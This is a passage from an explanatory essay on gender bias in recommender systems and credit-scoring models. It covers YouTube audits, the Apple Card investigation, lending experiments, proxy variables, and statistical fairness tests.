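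The larger differences were in the topics. Law and crime made up almost twice as large a share of the political videos shown to male-coded accounts as of those shown to female-coded accounts. That difference is far too large to be chance, even though the researchers compared about twenty topics. The difference for defence is less certain. Female-coded accounts got significantly more on international affairs and culture. The differences for macroeconomics and for left-leaning and right-leaning videos were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

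Female-coded accounts got more political videos overall, so a topic could make up a smaller share of those videos without being recommended much less often. Multiplying the averages gives defence roughly 3.0% of all recommendations for female-coded accounts and 3.3% for male-coded accounts. Macroeconomics made up about 1.0% for female-coded accounts and 0.6% for male-coded accounts. These results don't support the idea that YouTube keeps women away from economic news.

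A language model, GPT-5 mini, assigned the labels for topic and political leaning. In a 10% sample that the researchers checked by hand, 89.4% of the topic labels and 93.1% of the political labels were correct. The model based its political labels on each video's title and source, so it could have mislabeled partisan videos with neutral titles.

### What the accounts can and can't reveal

The accounts differed in what they watched, so the experiment can't show that YouTube treats people differently because of their gender. Someone who watches car and gaming videos may get more crime news because other fans of those videos watch crime news, whatever their gender. A woman who likes gaming would presumably get similar recommendations to the male-coded accounts.

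The choice of categories may also have affected some results. Male-coded accounts had three gendered categories, while female-coded accounts had two. That difference alone could explain why Tan and colleagues found a wider spread of video categories for male-coded accounts. It could also have raised the share of recommendations that counted as matching the male-coded accounts' interests, leaving a smaller share for politics.

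There is some evidence that YouTube's recommendations to an account followed those to similar accounts. Tan and colleagues grouped accounts that had received many of the same political videos. The topics that an account's group had clicked on predicted its next recommendations about as well as the topics it had clicked on itself. The topics clicked on by accounts with the same gender code in other groups did not positively predict them. This fits a system that relies more on similar viewing habits than on gender. But accounts in the same group already had similar histories, so YouTube could have been responding to each account's own history.

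### A model with gender built in

Tan and colleagues also built a small simulation to show how collaborative filtering could produce such differences. Each simulated user has a gender label and a list of 21 numbers for how much they see of each political topic. The lists start out random, with no difference between women and men on average. Each step then works like this:

1. Calculate how similar each pair of users is from their topic lists, and add a bonus β if they have the same gender label.
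2. Choose whose content to recommend, with a probability proportional to e^(similarity/τ). A smaller τ makes the system stick more closely to the most similar users.
3. Increase each topic in a user's list in proportion to how common it is both there and in the recommended content. Then rescale the list so that it adds up to 1.

If two users' topic lists are equally similar to a third user's, the bonus makes the one with the matching gender label e^(β/τ) times as likely to be a source of recommendations. With β = 0.02, that is 1.2 times when τ = 0.1 and 7.4 times when τ = 0.01. In the second case, if there are as many women as men, about 88% of a user's recommendations come from their own gender, so a small bonus can nearly separate the two groups. Step 3 then magnifies any small initial difference in topics.

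The simulation produced different topic mixes for the two labels over 150 steps. A larger bonus made the mixes differ more, up to a point, and a larger τ made them differ less.

The simulation shows that a slight preference for users of the same gender is enough to create a divide. It doesn't show that YouTube has such a preference, because the researchers built the preference into the model, and they say the model doesn't identify how YouTube works. It also can't explain why male-coded accounts got crime news in particular, because none of its rules link a topic to a gender. The simulated women are as likely to end up with crime news as the simulated men.

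The mechanism can operate without a male majority, but a majority would change its effects. If three-quarters of users were men and the same-gender bonus multiplied the odds by 7.4, men would get about 96% of their recommendations from other men, while women would get about 71% from other women. Men's topics would influence women's recommendations more than the reverse, much as in the simulated feedback loop on MovieLens.

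### Separating clicks from gender

A better test on YouTube would vary stated gender and viewing habits independently. Half of the accounts that watch car videos would say they belong to women and half to men, and the same for the accounts that watch style videos. Suppose law and crime then made up these shares of political recommendations:

| | Stated gender: male | Stated gender: female |
|---|---|---|
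| Watches car videos | 18% | 16% |
| Watches style videos | 11% | 9% |

Viewing habits would account for 7 points and stated gender for 2. Accounts in the same row follow the same viewing rule, so their own clicks could not explain the 2 points. For job ads, researchers could show all four groups paired ads like those for Domino's and Instacart, which would also keep price from distorting the comparison.

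Even this design would not fully explain the 7 points. An account that watches style videos might get less crime news because of what style videos are about, or because most other people who watch them are women and those women avoid crime news. The platform could tell which by retraining its recommender on men's records alone and giving it the same viewing histories. If style viewers still got less crime news, other women's clicks would not be needed to explain the difference. Outside researchers would need access to the company's data to run this test.

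## Past lending decisions and thin credit records

A recommender can record something about everyone who uses it, but a lender learns whether people repay only if they apply, get approved and take the loan. Women can drop out at each step. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 men and 1,000 women need credit, and 60% of the men and 40% of the women apply. If the lender approves 50% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants, and everyone approved takes the loan, its repayment records will cover 300 men and 160 women. Men will then make up 65% of the borrowers a model can learn from.

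Some women never apply for a loan because they can't reach the lender. Kelly and Mirpourian (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias, Financial Inclusion, and Gender*, give the example of a lending app in a country where more men than women own smartphones. Smith (2025), in *The Gendered Algorithm*, studied lending apps in low- and middle-income countries and found that women and men still differed in access and use. A first loan matters more than later ones because repaying it starts a credit history that the lender can use next time, so a woman whom the lender turns down misses the chance to start one.

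Women who do borrow may borrow less than men. In Chile in 2018, women made 43% of requests for consumer loans and asked for half as much as men on average, according to *Discriminacion de genero en el mercado de creditos de consumo* (Montoya and Undurraga, 2020). Records of small loans provide little data on how women would handle large ones.

A woman who is in the data may still have a thin credit record, meaning few accounts or a short history. Suppose one applicant has made 24 monthly payments on a single card and another has made 360 payments on three accounts over ten years, and neither has missed any. A borrower with a 2% chance of missing each payment has a 62% chance of making 24 in a row, but less than a 0.1% chance of making 360. The lender therefore has much less evidence that the first applicant is reliable, and may offer her worse terms even though she has never missed a payment.

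Including more women in the data would help a model trained on too few, and more information about each woman would help with thin records, but neither would correct wrong outcomes or fill in missing ones. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) gives an example that isn't specific to women. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, often don't report repaid loans, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit records. If 85 of 100 borrowers repay, their records could show 15 unpaid loans and no repaid ones. Adding 100 more borrowers with the same repayment rate would add 15 more unpaid loans and no repaid ones.

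### The Apple Card: one household, two credit records

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card, the Apple Card, in August 2019. On 7 November, the entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally share ownership of what they acquire during the marriage. Customer service couldn't explain the difference. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate accounts or assets, as PaymentsJournal's *Holy Algorithm Apple Card Shines with NY Banking Examiner* recounts.

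Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing.

The Department of Financial Services, New York's banking regulator, then investigated. It interviewed people who had complained, read several thousand pages of records and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. It mainly used regression, which can compare women and men while holding credit characteristics constant.

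The New York State Department of Financial Services found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of disparate treatment (basing decisions on sex) or disparate impact (a neutral rule that harms women without sufficient business justification). For each person who complained to the department, the bank could give lawful reasons such as credit score, income, debt or missed payments. The department criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

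Many of the couples believed that sharing finances entitled them to equal terms, which the department calls a common misconception. The spouses typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several cards and a credit line while the other had a single card. The application asked for all income, including a spouse's, so a woman could count her husband's salary but not his credit history.

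At the time, Apple Card customers couldn't add a spouse as an authorised user, someone who can spend on another person's account. Each spouse had to apply separately. The department also warns that lenders may give less weight to credit history built as an authorised user, even though the user is sometimes liable for the debt.

The investigation is good evidence that Goldman Sachs didn't treat women worse than men with similar records, but women's records may have been thinner on average. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women have long records, and a bank gives a $10,000 limit to people with long records and $4,000 to everyone else. Men's limits would average $8,200 and women's $7,000. A regression that controls for record length would show no gender gap, even though women's average limit is 15% lower. The department's report doesn't include approval rates or credit limits by gender, so outsiders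 can't tell whether the Apple Card had a gap like this.

The department says that lawful scoring can perpetuate inequality. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of the 1970s, US lenders typically required women to have a male co-signer. Lenders still test new models on past lending data, which can carry what the department calls "legacy bias".

### What a model learns when lenders refuse more women

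Longer credit histories can't make up for the missing outcomes of people whom the lender refused, a problem known as selective labels.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans with identical files. Loan officers meet the applicants and accurately judge each one's risk of default from details they don't write down. They approve men whose risk is below 20%, but only approve women whose risk is below 10%.

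| Risk the officer sees | Men | Women | Decision for men | Decision for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 40 | Approve | Approve |
| 15% | 40 | 40 | Approve | Refuse |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse |

Of the 80 men who get loans, 8 (10%) default, compared with 2 (5%) of the 40 women who get them. If the officers had approved everyone, 16% of both men and women would have defaulted.

A gender-aware model fitted to these loans predicts a 10% risk for men and 5% for women with the same file. If a lender then replaced its officers with the model and set a cut-off of 8%, it would approve every woman and refuse every man. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, call this "bias reversal": the more the officers discriminated against a group, the more the model favours it. Their argument comes down to one equation:

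predicted chance of repaying = μ + E[u | u ≥ t − μ]

Here μ is the average chance of repaying for everyone in the group with that file, u is how far the officer's extra information moves a person's estimated chance above or below μ, and t is the officer's cut-off. A stricter cut-off raises the average u among borrowers. In the example, μ is 84% for both groups. The average u is 6 percentage points for approved men and 11 for approved women, so the predictions are 90% and 95%.

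The reversal doesn't help the 40 women with a 15% risk whom the officers refused. Men with the same risk got loans and started credit histories. The model also has no data on these women. If the lender relied on the model and approved all 100 women, it would expect 5 defaults but get 16. Copying the records of the 40 approved women wouldn't help, because none of those records comes from a woman the officers refused.

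The result also depends on what the developers train the model to predict:

| What the model predicts | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Default, using approved applicants only | 10% | 5% |
| Approval by an officer | 80% | 40% |
| Approval followed by repayment | 72% | 38% |

The second and third models both reproduce the officers' bias, the third because it counts every refused applicant as a failure. A gender-blind model of default would predict an 8.3% default risk for everyone in this example, though with real files it could partly distinguish women from men through proxies.

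Bias reversal requires officers to know something that the data leave out. If they had used only the written file, approved women would be typical of women with the same file, and the model's estimates for them would be right, though it would have no women with weaker files to learn from. The officers must also judge women about as accurately as they judge men. If they had picked 40 women at random, about 16% would have defaulted, and the model would rate women as riskier than men. Rambachan and Roth acknowledge that differences in how accurately people judge each group could change their conclusions. Their simulation supports bias reversal, but it uses police searches in New York, not loans.

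### Do loan officers hold women to a stricter standard?

Women in Chile repay loans better than men. This could be because lenders hold women to a stricter cut-off for approval, or because women are safer borrowers who face the same cut-off as men. Average repayment rates can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment can test directly whether loan officers treat similar applicants differently.

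In *Bad Taste*, Montoya, Parrado and colleagues (2020) ran a lending experiment with real applicants, because Chilean banks check identities and would have spotted fake ones. They recruited 404 people, 58% of them women, and assigned each person four loan requests for amounts between $1,500 and $13,500. The women and men had similar incomes, education, jobs and credit histories. The applicants emailed standard requests to randomly assigned loan officers and were not allowed to negotiate. The sample included 629 officers at nine banks.

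The approval rate was 18.3% lower for women than for men. If officers approved 40% of men's requests, they would approve about 33% of women's. Most of the gap came from officers who had shown a preference for male clients in an earlier survey. Their approval rate was 54% lower for women, while the researchers found no discrimination in either direction among the others.

The researchers could assign loan requests at random but not gender, so the women and men may have differed in unmeasured ways. The invitation also told participants that the study was about gender gaps, although the standard emails left them little room to influence the result. Participants never sent about 19% of the requests, with no significant difference between women and men. They were aged 25 to 35 and mostly new to the bank, so the gap may differ for older people and existing customers.

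Montoya and colleagues also analysed real loan applications from 2013 to 2016 and found that, after accounting for borrowers' characteristics, approval rates for women and men were about equal. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiment, because the women who apply might be stronger candidates in ways the records don't show. Lenders could then hold women to a stricter standard and still approve them at the same rate as men. An audit of past decisions can therefore miss discrimination that an experiment detects.

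The researchers told half of the officers that women repay better than men. In the published version, *Bad Taste* (Montoya, Parrado and colleagues, 2026), biased officers updated their beliefs but discriminated as much as before. In the 2020 version, officers who preferred men discriminated even more after reading the message. Both results suggest that the officers were acting on a preference, not just on a mistaken belief about repayment.

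Bias can also affect a loan's terms. In Brock and De Haas's *Discriminatory Lending*, loan officers at a Turkish bank reviewed real past applications from entrepreneurs, with the applicant's gender assigned at random. Officers approved applications presented as men's and women's at the same rate, but were 26% more likely to require a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if the borrower doesn't) when the applicant appeared to be a woman. The difference was concentrated among young, inexperienced and gender-biased officers, and mainly affected women in male-dominated industries. Montoya and colleagues caution that these officers never dealt with the applicants, so they might behave differently in real lending. If they behave the same way, a woman with no guarantor could be missing from the repayment data even though the bank recorded no refusal.

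### Audits in India, Mexico and Colombia

Automated lending could avoid some of these biases. A 2021 report by Kelly and Mirpourian for Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works to bring more women into the financial system, examined whether it does. The report, produced with funding from Visa Foundation, draws on interviews with people in digital lending and experiments on synthetic data. It explains how an algorithm could disadvantage women but can't show how often that happens.

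The organisation and the University of Zurich then audited real lenders, with funding from data.org. One was Lendingkart, an Indian company that lends to small businesses and makes nearly all its decisions automatically. Lendingkart was also a partner in the project and worked with the auditors on ways to attract more women.

Kelly (2022) reports in *In a world of gender bias, Lendingkart's AI-based credit model stands apart* that the audit found similar credit scores, approval chances, loan sizes and interest rates for women and men. Women and men also repaid equally often. In the wider market, 7% of men's loans and 4% of women's were non-performing, meaning seriously overdue. If Lendingkart held women to a stricter standard, one would expect its female customers to repay better than its male ones, so equal repayment is some evidence that it doesn't.

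Most of Lendingkart's applicants are men, yet the audit suggests that majority-male data does not always produce a biased credit model, though it covers only one lender. The auditors were more concerned about the shortage of female applicants than about the scores, and warned that the imbalance could bias the model over time.

*Check Your Bias!*, a fuller account by Mirpourian, Fu and Kelly, reports that women were approved slightly less often than men, a statistically significant difference. The gap disappeared when the auditors removed applications that had failed Lendingkart's policy rules. One rule requires the applicant to own the business, and more women than men failed it, for example because they were applying on behalf of a male relative. The rule seems reasonable, but removing such cases means the audit tests the scoring under the lender's rules, not whether the rules are fair.

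The other two lenders relied more on human judgement. At a large Mexican bank, women were about 1.5 percentage points more likely to get approval than similar men. At Aflore, a Colombian lender, their advantage was 0.3 to 0.8 points. Yet at both lenders, the auditors concluded that refused women were more likely than refused men to have been able to repay. In Mexico, the problem was worse among women who had received home visits. At Aflore, a third of applicants had no credit history, and loan officers assessed them more subjectively.

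Nobody observed whether the refused applicants would have repaid, so the auditors predicted it from borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. This technique, called reject inference, is itself subject to the selective-labels problem. In the earlier example, it would give the refused women a 5% risk of default, when their true risk is 23%, and the refused men 10%, when theirs is 40%. It correctly ranks the women as less risky than the men in this case, but greatly underestimates the risk for both groups.

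Women refused by the Mexican bank could look safer than refused men even if the bank used the same cut-off for both, because female applicants may have better credit scores in general. Refused women averaged 545 and refused men 539, and approved women also scored higher than approved men, 561 against 554. Mirpourian and colleagues proposed a better test, in which the bank would approve a random selection of narrowly refused applicants and see who repaid. The bank had other priorities and didn't run it.

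### Gender combined with age, marriage and children

A model can treat women and men equally on average but still disadvantage some women. In *Fair Models in Credit* (2023), Kim, Lessmann and colleagues looked for such cases among 129,457 people who had borrowed up to €700 from an online lender in Spain. Women were 41% of the borrowers, and 65% of the women repaid, compared with 64% of the men.

The researchers trained a model to predict repayment without using gender, age, marital status or children as inputs. They compared how often it would approve people in different groups. The measure below averages two differences in approval rates, one among people who repaid and one among people who defaulted. A negative figure means the first group fares worse.

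| Comparison | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Women and men overall | +0.9 |
| Women and men with three or more children | −4.2 |
| Women with three or more children and childless women | −6.2 |
| Men with three or more children and childless men | −0.1 |
| Single mothers and other women | −6.3 |
| Single fathers and other men | −7.4 |
| Under-25s with one or two children and childless under-25s | −14.0 |
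| Married under-25s and older married people | −15.1 |

Kim and colleagues count a difference of more than 10 points as unfair. No gap between women and men is that large, even within groups defined by age, marital status or children. The largest gaps involve young people, especially those who are married or have children. Having three or more children is linked to a lower chance of approval for women but makes almost no difference for men, a pattern the overall gender comparison does not show. Only 4% of borrowers had that many children, so some of this could be due to chance.

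Real differences in repayment explain part of the larger gaps. Among under-25s with one or two children, 52% repaid, compared with about 65% of all borrowers. A model that predicts risk well will approve a smaller share of such a group, and some of the people it refuses would have repaid.

Credit records didn't put women at a disadvantage in this sample. When the researchers used only application and credit-bureau data, leaving out bank transactions and device data, the model's approval rate was about 6 percentage points higher for women than for men. But everyone in the data had already received a loan, so the study can't show how the model would treat women the lender had refused, including any refused because their credit records were too thin.

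## What a credit model learns when gender is removed

Developers often delete gender from a credit model's inputs to try to make it fair, and the law in many countries requires this. The other inputs still differ between women and men, so US models that leave out gender and race can still favour some groups (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025, *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*). Deleting gender can help or hurt women, depending largely on whether women in the data default more or less often than men with similar files, and on how well the model can still distinguish women from men.

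### How permitted variables reveal gender

Suppose 30% of a lender's applicants are women, and three facts on the application form are more common among women than men (the figures are invented):

| Fact | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in health or social care | 30% | 10% | 3 |
| Earns less than £25,000 | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| Wants the loan for furniture | 45% | 30% | 1.5 |

Before using any facts from the form, the odds that an applicant is a woman are 30 to 70, or 0.43. Each fact that applies multiplies the odds by its ratio. If all three apply, the odds rise to 0.43 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.9, which is a probability of 79%. Any one fact alone would raise the probability to at most 56%. If none of the three applies, it drops to 15%. The multiplication assumes that the facts are unrelated within each gender. In practice they are related (care jobs pay badly, for instance), so together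 they are somewhat weaker evidence of gender than this calculation suggests.

Hurlin and colleagues give a similar example, in which income, sector and employment history together reveal gender. Such combinations can affect a credit model's results if they are associated with repayment, even if the model never predicts anyone's gender. Logistic regression usually gives each fact a separate weight, while more flexible models such as neural networks can respond to particular combinations, so they can pick up gender indirectly in more ways.

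Researchers measure how much the permitted variables reveal about gender by training a second model to predict it from them. The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy can mislead, because a model that classified all the applicants above as men would be right 70% of the time.

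A high score doesn't show that women are worse off, because the second model might rely on variables that the credit model doesn't use. Even when the credit model does use those variables, they may make its estimates for women more accurate. In the earlier example of 200 borrowers, a proxy such as occupation would have reduced the gender-blind model's overestimate of women's risk.

The same information can hurt women if the software has a different goal. In *AI lending will make finance deals even more unfair for women*, Amaral describes a study of more than 50,000 Canadian car loans. The researchers used machine learning to set the commissions that lenders pay salespeople, aiming to raise profit. Profit rose by 8%, but the benefit of the loans to borrowers fell by 42% for women and 17% for men. This measure of benefit combines the interest rate, the chance of approval and the salesperson's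 effort. Amaral suspects that the software learned from past deals that women tolerate worse offers, but the study didn't test this.

### Guessing gender from Taiwanese card records

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, looked for gender proxies in a public dataset of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. They built models to predict default in twelve configurations, combining two algorithms (logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees), three ways of correcting for the shortage of defaulters, and inputs with or without personal details such as age and marital status. In each configuration, they also trained a model to predict gender from the other variables.

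The best of these models predicted gender with an AUC of 0.65. Age was the strongest predictor among the personal details, followed by marital status. Among the financial variables, the credit limit and the most recent bill were the strongest predictors. Predictions were better when the model had the personal details than when it had only financial data.

An AUC of 0.65 means that the model would put a random woman and a random man in the wrong order 35% of the time, so these records predict gender only weakly. A male majority can't explain this link, since about 60% of the clients are women.

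Navya and colleagues found no substantial gender gap in approvals or errors. The ratio between women's and men's approval rates was close to 1 in all twelve configurations, and the differences in approval and error rates were close to zero. They nevertheless conclude that the models contain hidden discrimination, partly because some variables influenced predictions differently for women and men. Age showed the largest difference, with a t-statistic of about 7, but in a comparison of 30,000 people, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation is enough to produce that figure. The audit is good evidence that removing gender from the data doesn't remove all information about it, but it doesn't show that any woman received a worse decision.

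### Car loans: more women accepted when the model knows gender

Researchers can test whether removing gender affects applicants by building the same model with and without it and comparing the decisions. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) did this in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences?*, using 79,386 car loans that a European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Women were 27% of the customers and defaulted less often than men (1.30% against 1.82%), where default meant missing two monthly payments in a row.

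Women's odds of default were 29% lower than men's in the raw figures, and 37% lower with the other facts on the application held constant. The difference grows because their applications made women in this dataset look riskier than they were. Unmarried people defaulted more, and women made up 41% of the unmarried customers but only 23% of the rest.

When the researchers removed gender, other variables took over some of its role. A typically female occupation had reduced the odds of default by 40%, and now reduced them by 46%. The penalty for being divorced or widowed shrank, because those groups contain many women. But the proxies replaced gender only in part. These are the results for unmarried customers if the lender refused 60% of them:

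| Model | Men refused | Women refused |
|---|---|---|
| Without gender | 65% | 54% |
| With gender | 71% | 45% |

Including gender in the credit model raised women's acceptance rate from 46% to 55%. Men's fell from 35% to 29%, since the total number of loans stayed the same. Andreeva and Matuszyk left out married customers because husbands often apply on a couple's behalf.

On loans held back for testing, the model's AUC for predicting default was 0.890 both with and without gender. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss that removing gender changed who got the loans.

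All these people had already received loans, so the refusals are simulated. A lender with so few defaults would be unlikely to refuse 60% of its customers. Finextra's *Gendered credit scoring increases women's chance of credit acceptance* quotes Andreeva's warning against extending the result to other groups and types of credit.

### When men's patterns set the weights

Andreeva and Matuszyk also fitted one model to men alone and another to women alone. Their coefficients show how a mostly male dataset affected the shared model. The table gives the number by which each characteristic multiplies the odds of default:

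| Characteristic | Shared model without gender | Men only | Women only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, compared with married | 4.3 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Divorced, compared with married | 6.3 | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Up to a year in the job, compared with seven or more | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Three or more children, compared with none | 1.4 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Being single or divorced is a much weaker sign of credit risk for women than for men, and the differences are too large to attribute to chance. For every characteristic except divorce, the shared model's estimate is closer to the men's than to the women's. Its estimates for single and divorced people are about twice those of the women-only model, so it penalises single and divorced women too heavily relative to married women. Having many children, by contrast, is a stronger sign of risk for women than for men. The estimate for women is imprecise (the plausible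 range is about 1.4 to 6.4), but it fits the earlier Spanish result for women with three or more children.

Adding gender as one more input lowers every woman's odds by the same proportion but leaves the multiplier for being single at 4.4 for everyone. To fix these weights, a developer would have to let the effect of each characteristic differ by gender or fit separate models for women and men.

Even separate models for men and women might not predict equally well for both. In the test data, the shared model without gender had an AUC of 0.91 for men and 0.79 for women. A model fitted only to women raised their AUC to 0.81, but the test data included only 55 defaults by women, so the improvement could be due to chance. Women's defaults may depend on things the application form doesn't cover, or the training data may have too few of them to learn from (220, compared with 847 for men).

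### Three sets of rules for the same fintech loans

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues ran a larger comparison in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*. They used public data on more than 300,000 borrowers from Home Credit, an international consumer lender, and simulated three legal regimes. Ovchinnikov (2022) describes these regimes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*. Lenders could collect gender and use it in the model, collect it but not use it for individual decisions, or neither collect nor use it.

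Ovchinnikov's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* (INSEAD Knowledge) reports that excluding gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. In one simulation reported in *AI Bias* (Smith School of Business), including gender in the model would have cut women's rejection rate by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. Women's gains therefore need not come at men's expense, although they did in the car-loan comparison, where the number of loans was fixed.

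The 2.8 figure is based on a measure of discrimination that compares the repayment rates of approved women and approved men. If 95% of approved women and 93% of approved men repay, the gap is 2 points, which suggests that women had to meet a stricter standard. But women could also be safer borrowers, the same ambiguity as in Chile's repayment rates. The figure is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. A rise from 0.5 to 1.4 points and a rise from 5 to 14 points would both be 2.8-fold increases.

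INSEAD Knowledge explains the mechanism with years of work experience. Women are better borrowers than men with the same experience, so a woman with three years can be as safe as a man with five. Suppose that among applicants with three years' experience, 20% of men and 8% of women would default, and the lender's cut-off is 15%. A model that can't distinguish them predicts the average, which depends on how many of each are in the data:

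| Training data | Predicted risk | Decision for men | Decision for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% men | 17.6% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 50% men | 14% | Approve | Approve |
| Any mix, with gender as an input | 20% for men, 8% for women | Refuse | Approve |

Here the number of men in the data directly determines whether safe female applicants get loans. If women and men with the same experience were equally risky, that number would have no effect. According to INSEAD Knowledge, men make up about 80% of past borrowers on average worldwide, but the ratio in Home Credit's data may differ.

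Averaging explains most of the harm in simple statistical models. With machine learning, Kelley and colleagues attribute it to changes in how developers build the model, including which variables they create and keep. This could happen with the car-loan data, where having three or more children significantly predicted default among women but not in the shared model. A developer who kept only significant variables would drop that one, and the model would lose information about women. Machine-learning models still discriminated less than logistic regression and earned more profit.

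### Remedies, including guessing gender on purpose

Some remedies use gender to build the model but not to decide on applications. Developers can discard some men's records, duplicate women's records, or use gender to choose the model's settings and then fit its weights without it. All three reduced discrimination but lowered accuracy and profit by varying amounts.

Copying women's records did little for music recommendations because a recommender has each listener's own history. It helps more here because a gender-blind credit model may have to give one risk estimate to everyone with the same file. In the table, rebalancing lowers that estimate from 17.6% to 14%. Women then get loans, but so do men with a 20% risk, which costs the lender money. Approved women may also pay interest based on a 14% risk when theirs is 8%.

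The most effective of these remedies was to guess each applicant's gender. A lender that operates in several countries could train a second model where it is allowed to collect gender, then use that model's guesses elsewhere. In the simulation, the guesses were up to 91% accurate, and using them cut discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. The guesses rely on the same leakage that Navya and colleagues treat as evidence of hidden bias, but here it is used to help women.

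The model would be most likely to mistake a woman for a man if her job, income and borrowing resembled a typical man's, and she could then be refused a loan that she would have repaid. A man mistaken for a woman could get a loan that the lender should have refused.

### When removing gender appears to be enough

Hurlin and colleagues judged gender-blind models more favourably. Their main dataset contains 1,000 German consumer loans, 690 to men and 310 to women. Women defaulted more often than men (35% against 28%), the reverse of the pattern in the car loans, so including gender in a model could lower women's scores.

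They ask whether a gap between women and men is larger than chance would explain. For approval rates, they use this formula:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a model approves 225 of the 310 women (73%) and 545 of the 690 men (79%), for an overall rate of 77%. If both were approved at that overall rate, about 239 women and 531 men would be approved, and 71 women and 159 men refused. Summing the χ² terms for these four groups gives about 5.0, which is above the 3.84 cut-off for 5% significance, so the model would fail the test for equal approval rates. The test for equal opportunity applies the same formula only to people who repaid.

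The results are p-values. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the model satisfied the fairness rule. A p-value below 0.05 counts as a failure.

| Model | Approval rates, with gender | Approval rates, without gender | Equal opportunity, without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0003 | 0.073 | 0.77 |
| Decision tree | 0.010 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
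| Random forest | 0.035 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | <0.0001 | 0.097 | 0.42 |
| Support vector machine | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Neural network | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.66 |

All six models failed the test for equal approval rates between men and women when gender was an input, and only the neural network still failed when gender was removed. Even the neural network showed no detectable gap in approval rates between men and women who repaid. Women defaulted more often in this dataset, so a difference in approval rates could partly reflect a real difference in risk.

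Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is fair. With 310 women, 690 men and an approval rate of 77%, any gap smaller than about 5.6 percentage points passes. If the true gap were 5 points, the test would miss it about 59% of the time. The test is even weaker for errors among people who default, because the data include only 109 women and 191 men who defaulted. If the lender approved half of them, a gap of up to 12 points could pass. The p-values of 0.073 for logistic regression and 0.097 for XGBoost are therefore weak evidence that either model is fair.

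Five of the gender-blind models passed all six of the researchers' fairness tests, even though some of the fairness definitions used in those tests are mathematically incompatible when women and men default at different rates. Hurlin and colleagues explain that the incompatibility applies to the true rates, while a sample may be too small to reveal every violation. Unless the difference in default rates is itself due to chance, the tests probably missed at least some real gaps.

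The team also used the Taiwanese card data, setting aside 8,575 clients for testing. Most models passed again, but XGBoost and the neural network failed on approval rates, and XGBoost also failed on equal opportunity. In a sample that large, a gap of about 1.5 percentage points can be enough to fail if 85% of clients are approved, so these failures are compatible with the near-equal approval rates that Navya and colleagues found.

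### The same data, a different verdict

Small choices in building a model can change whether it is judged fair. Hurlin and colleagues built a second decision tree from the same German data, again without gender, and changed only the range of settings that the computer searched, such as how many levels the tree could have. The p-value for approval rates fell from 0.53 to 0.02, and for equal opportunity from 0.89 to 0.01, so the second tree was judged unfair on two measures that the first had passed.

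The second tree was less accurate, classifying 79.0% of borrowers correctly instead of 81.5%. But lower accuracy doesn't explain the failures in general. When the researchers tried 891 ranges of settings, they found 33 comparable trees that failed on approval rates, and one of these classified 82.1% correctly. A lender could therefore look for a fairer model without giving up accuracy, but it could also keep changing the settings until a model happened to pass.

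Checking for proxies one at a time can miss the cause of an approval gap. In the second tree, setting the "has a telephone" variable to the same value for everyone made the gap statistically undetectable, although having a telephone was only weakly related to gender and default. The variable mattered because of how the tree combined it with others. Deleting a suspect variable and retraining may not fix the problem. When the researchers deleted credit history, the new tree still failed, probably because related variables took its place.

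### Machine learning and logistic regression in Romania

More flexible models don't always produce larger gender gaps. Stancu (2025), in *Hidden Bias?*, compared logistic regression with three machine-learning methods on Romanian mortgages from 2017 to 2023. These are the gaps between women and men when the models included gender, with AUC for predicting default:

| Model | AUC with gender | AUC without gender | Gap in predicted outcomes | Equal-opportunity gap |
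|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.70 | 10.4 points | 7.7 points |
| Random forest | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Neural network | 0.72 | 0.71 | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Support vector machine | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.3 points | 0.8 points |

Stancu found no overall discrimination and judged random forest the best combination of accuracy and fairness. Where gaps appeared, they slightly disadvantaged men with random forest and women with the other three models. The support vector machine's small gaps are weak evidence of fairness because the model was barely better than guessing at separating good borrowers from bad ones.

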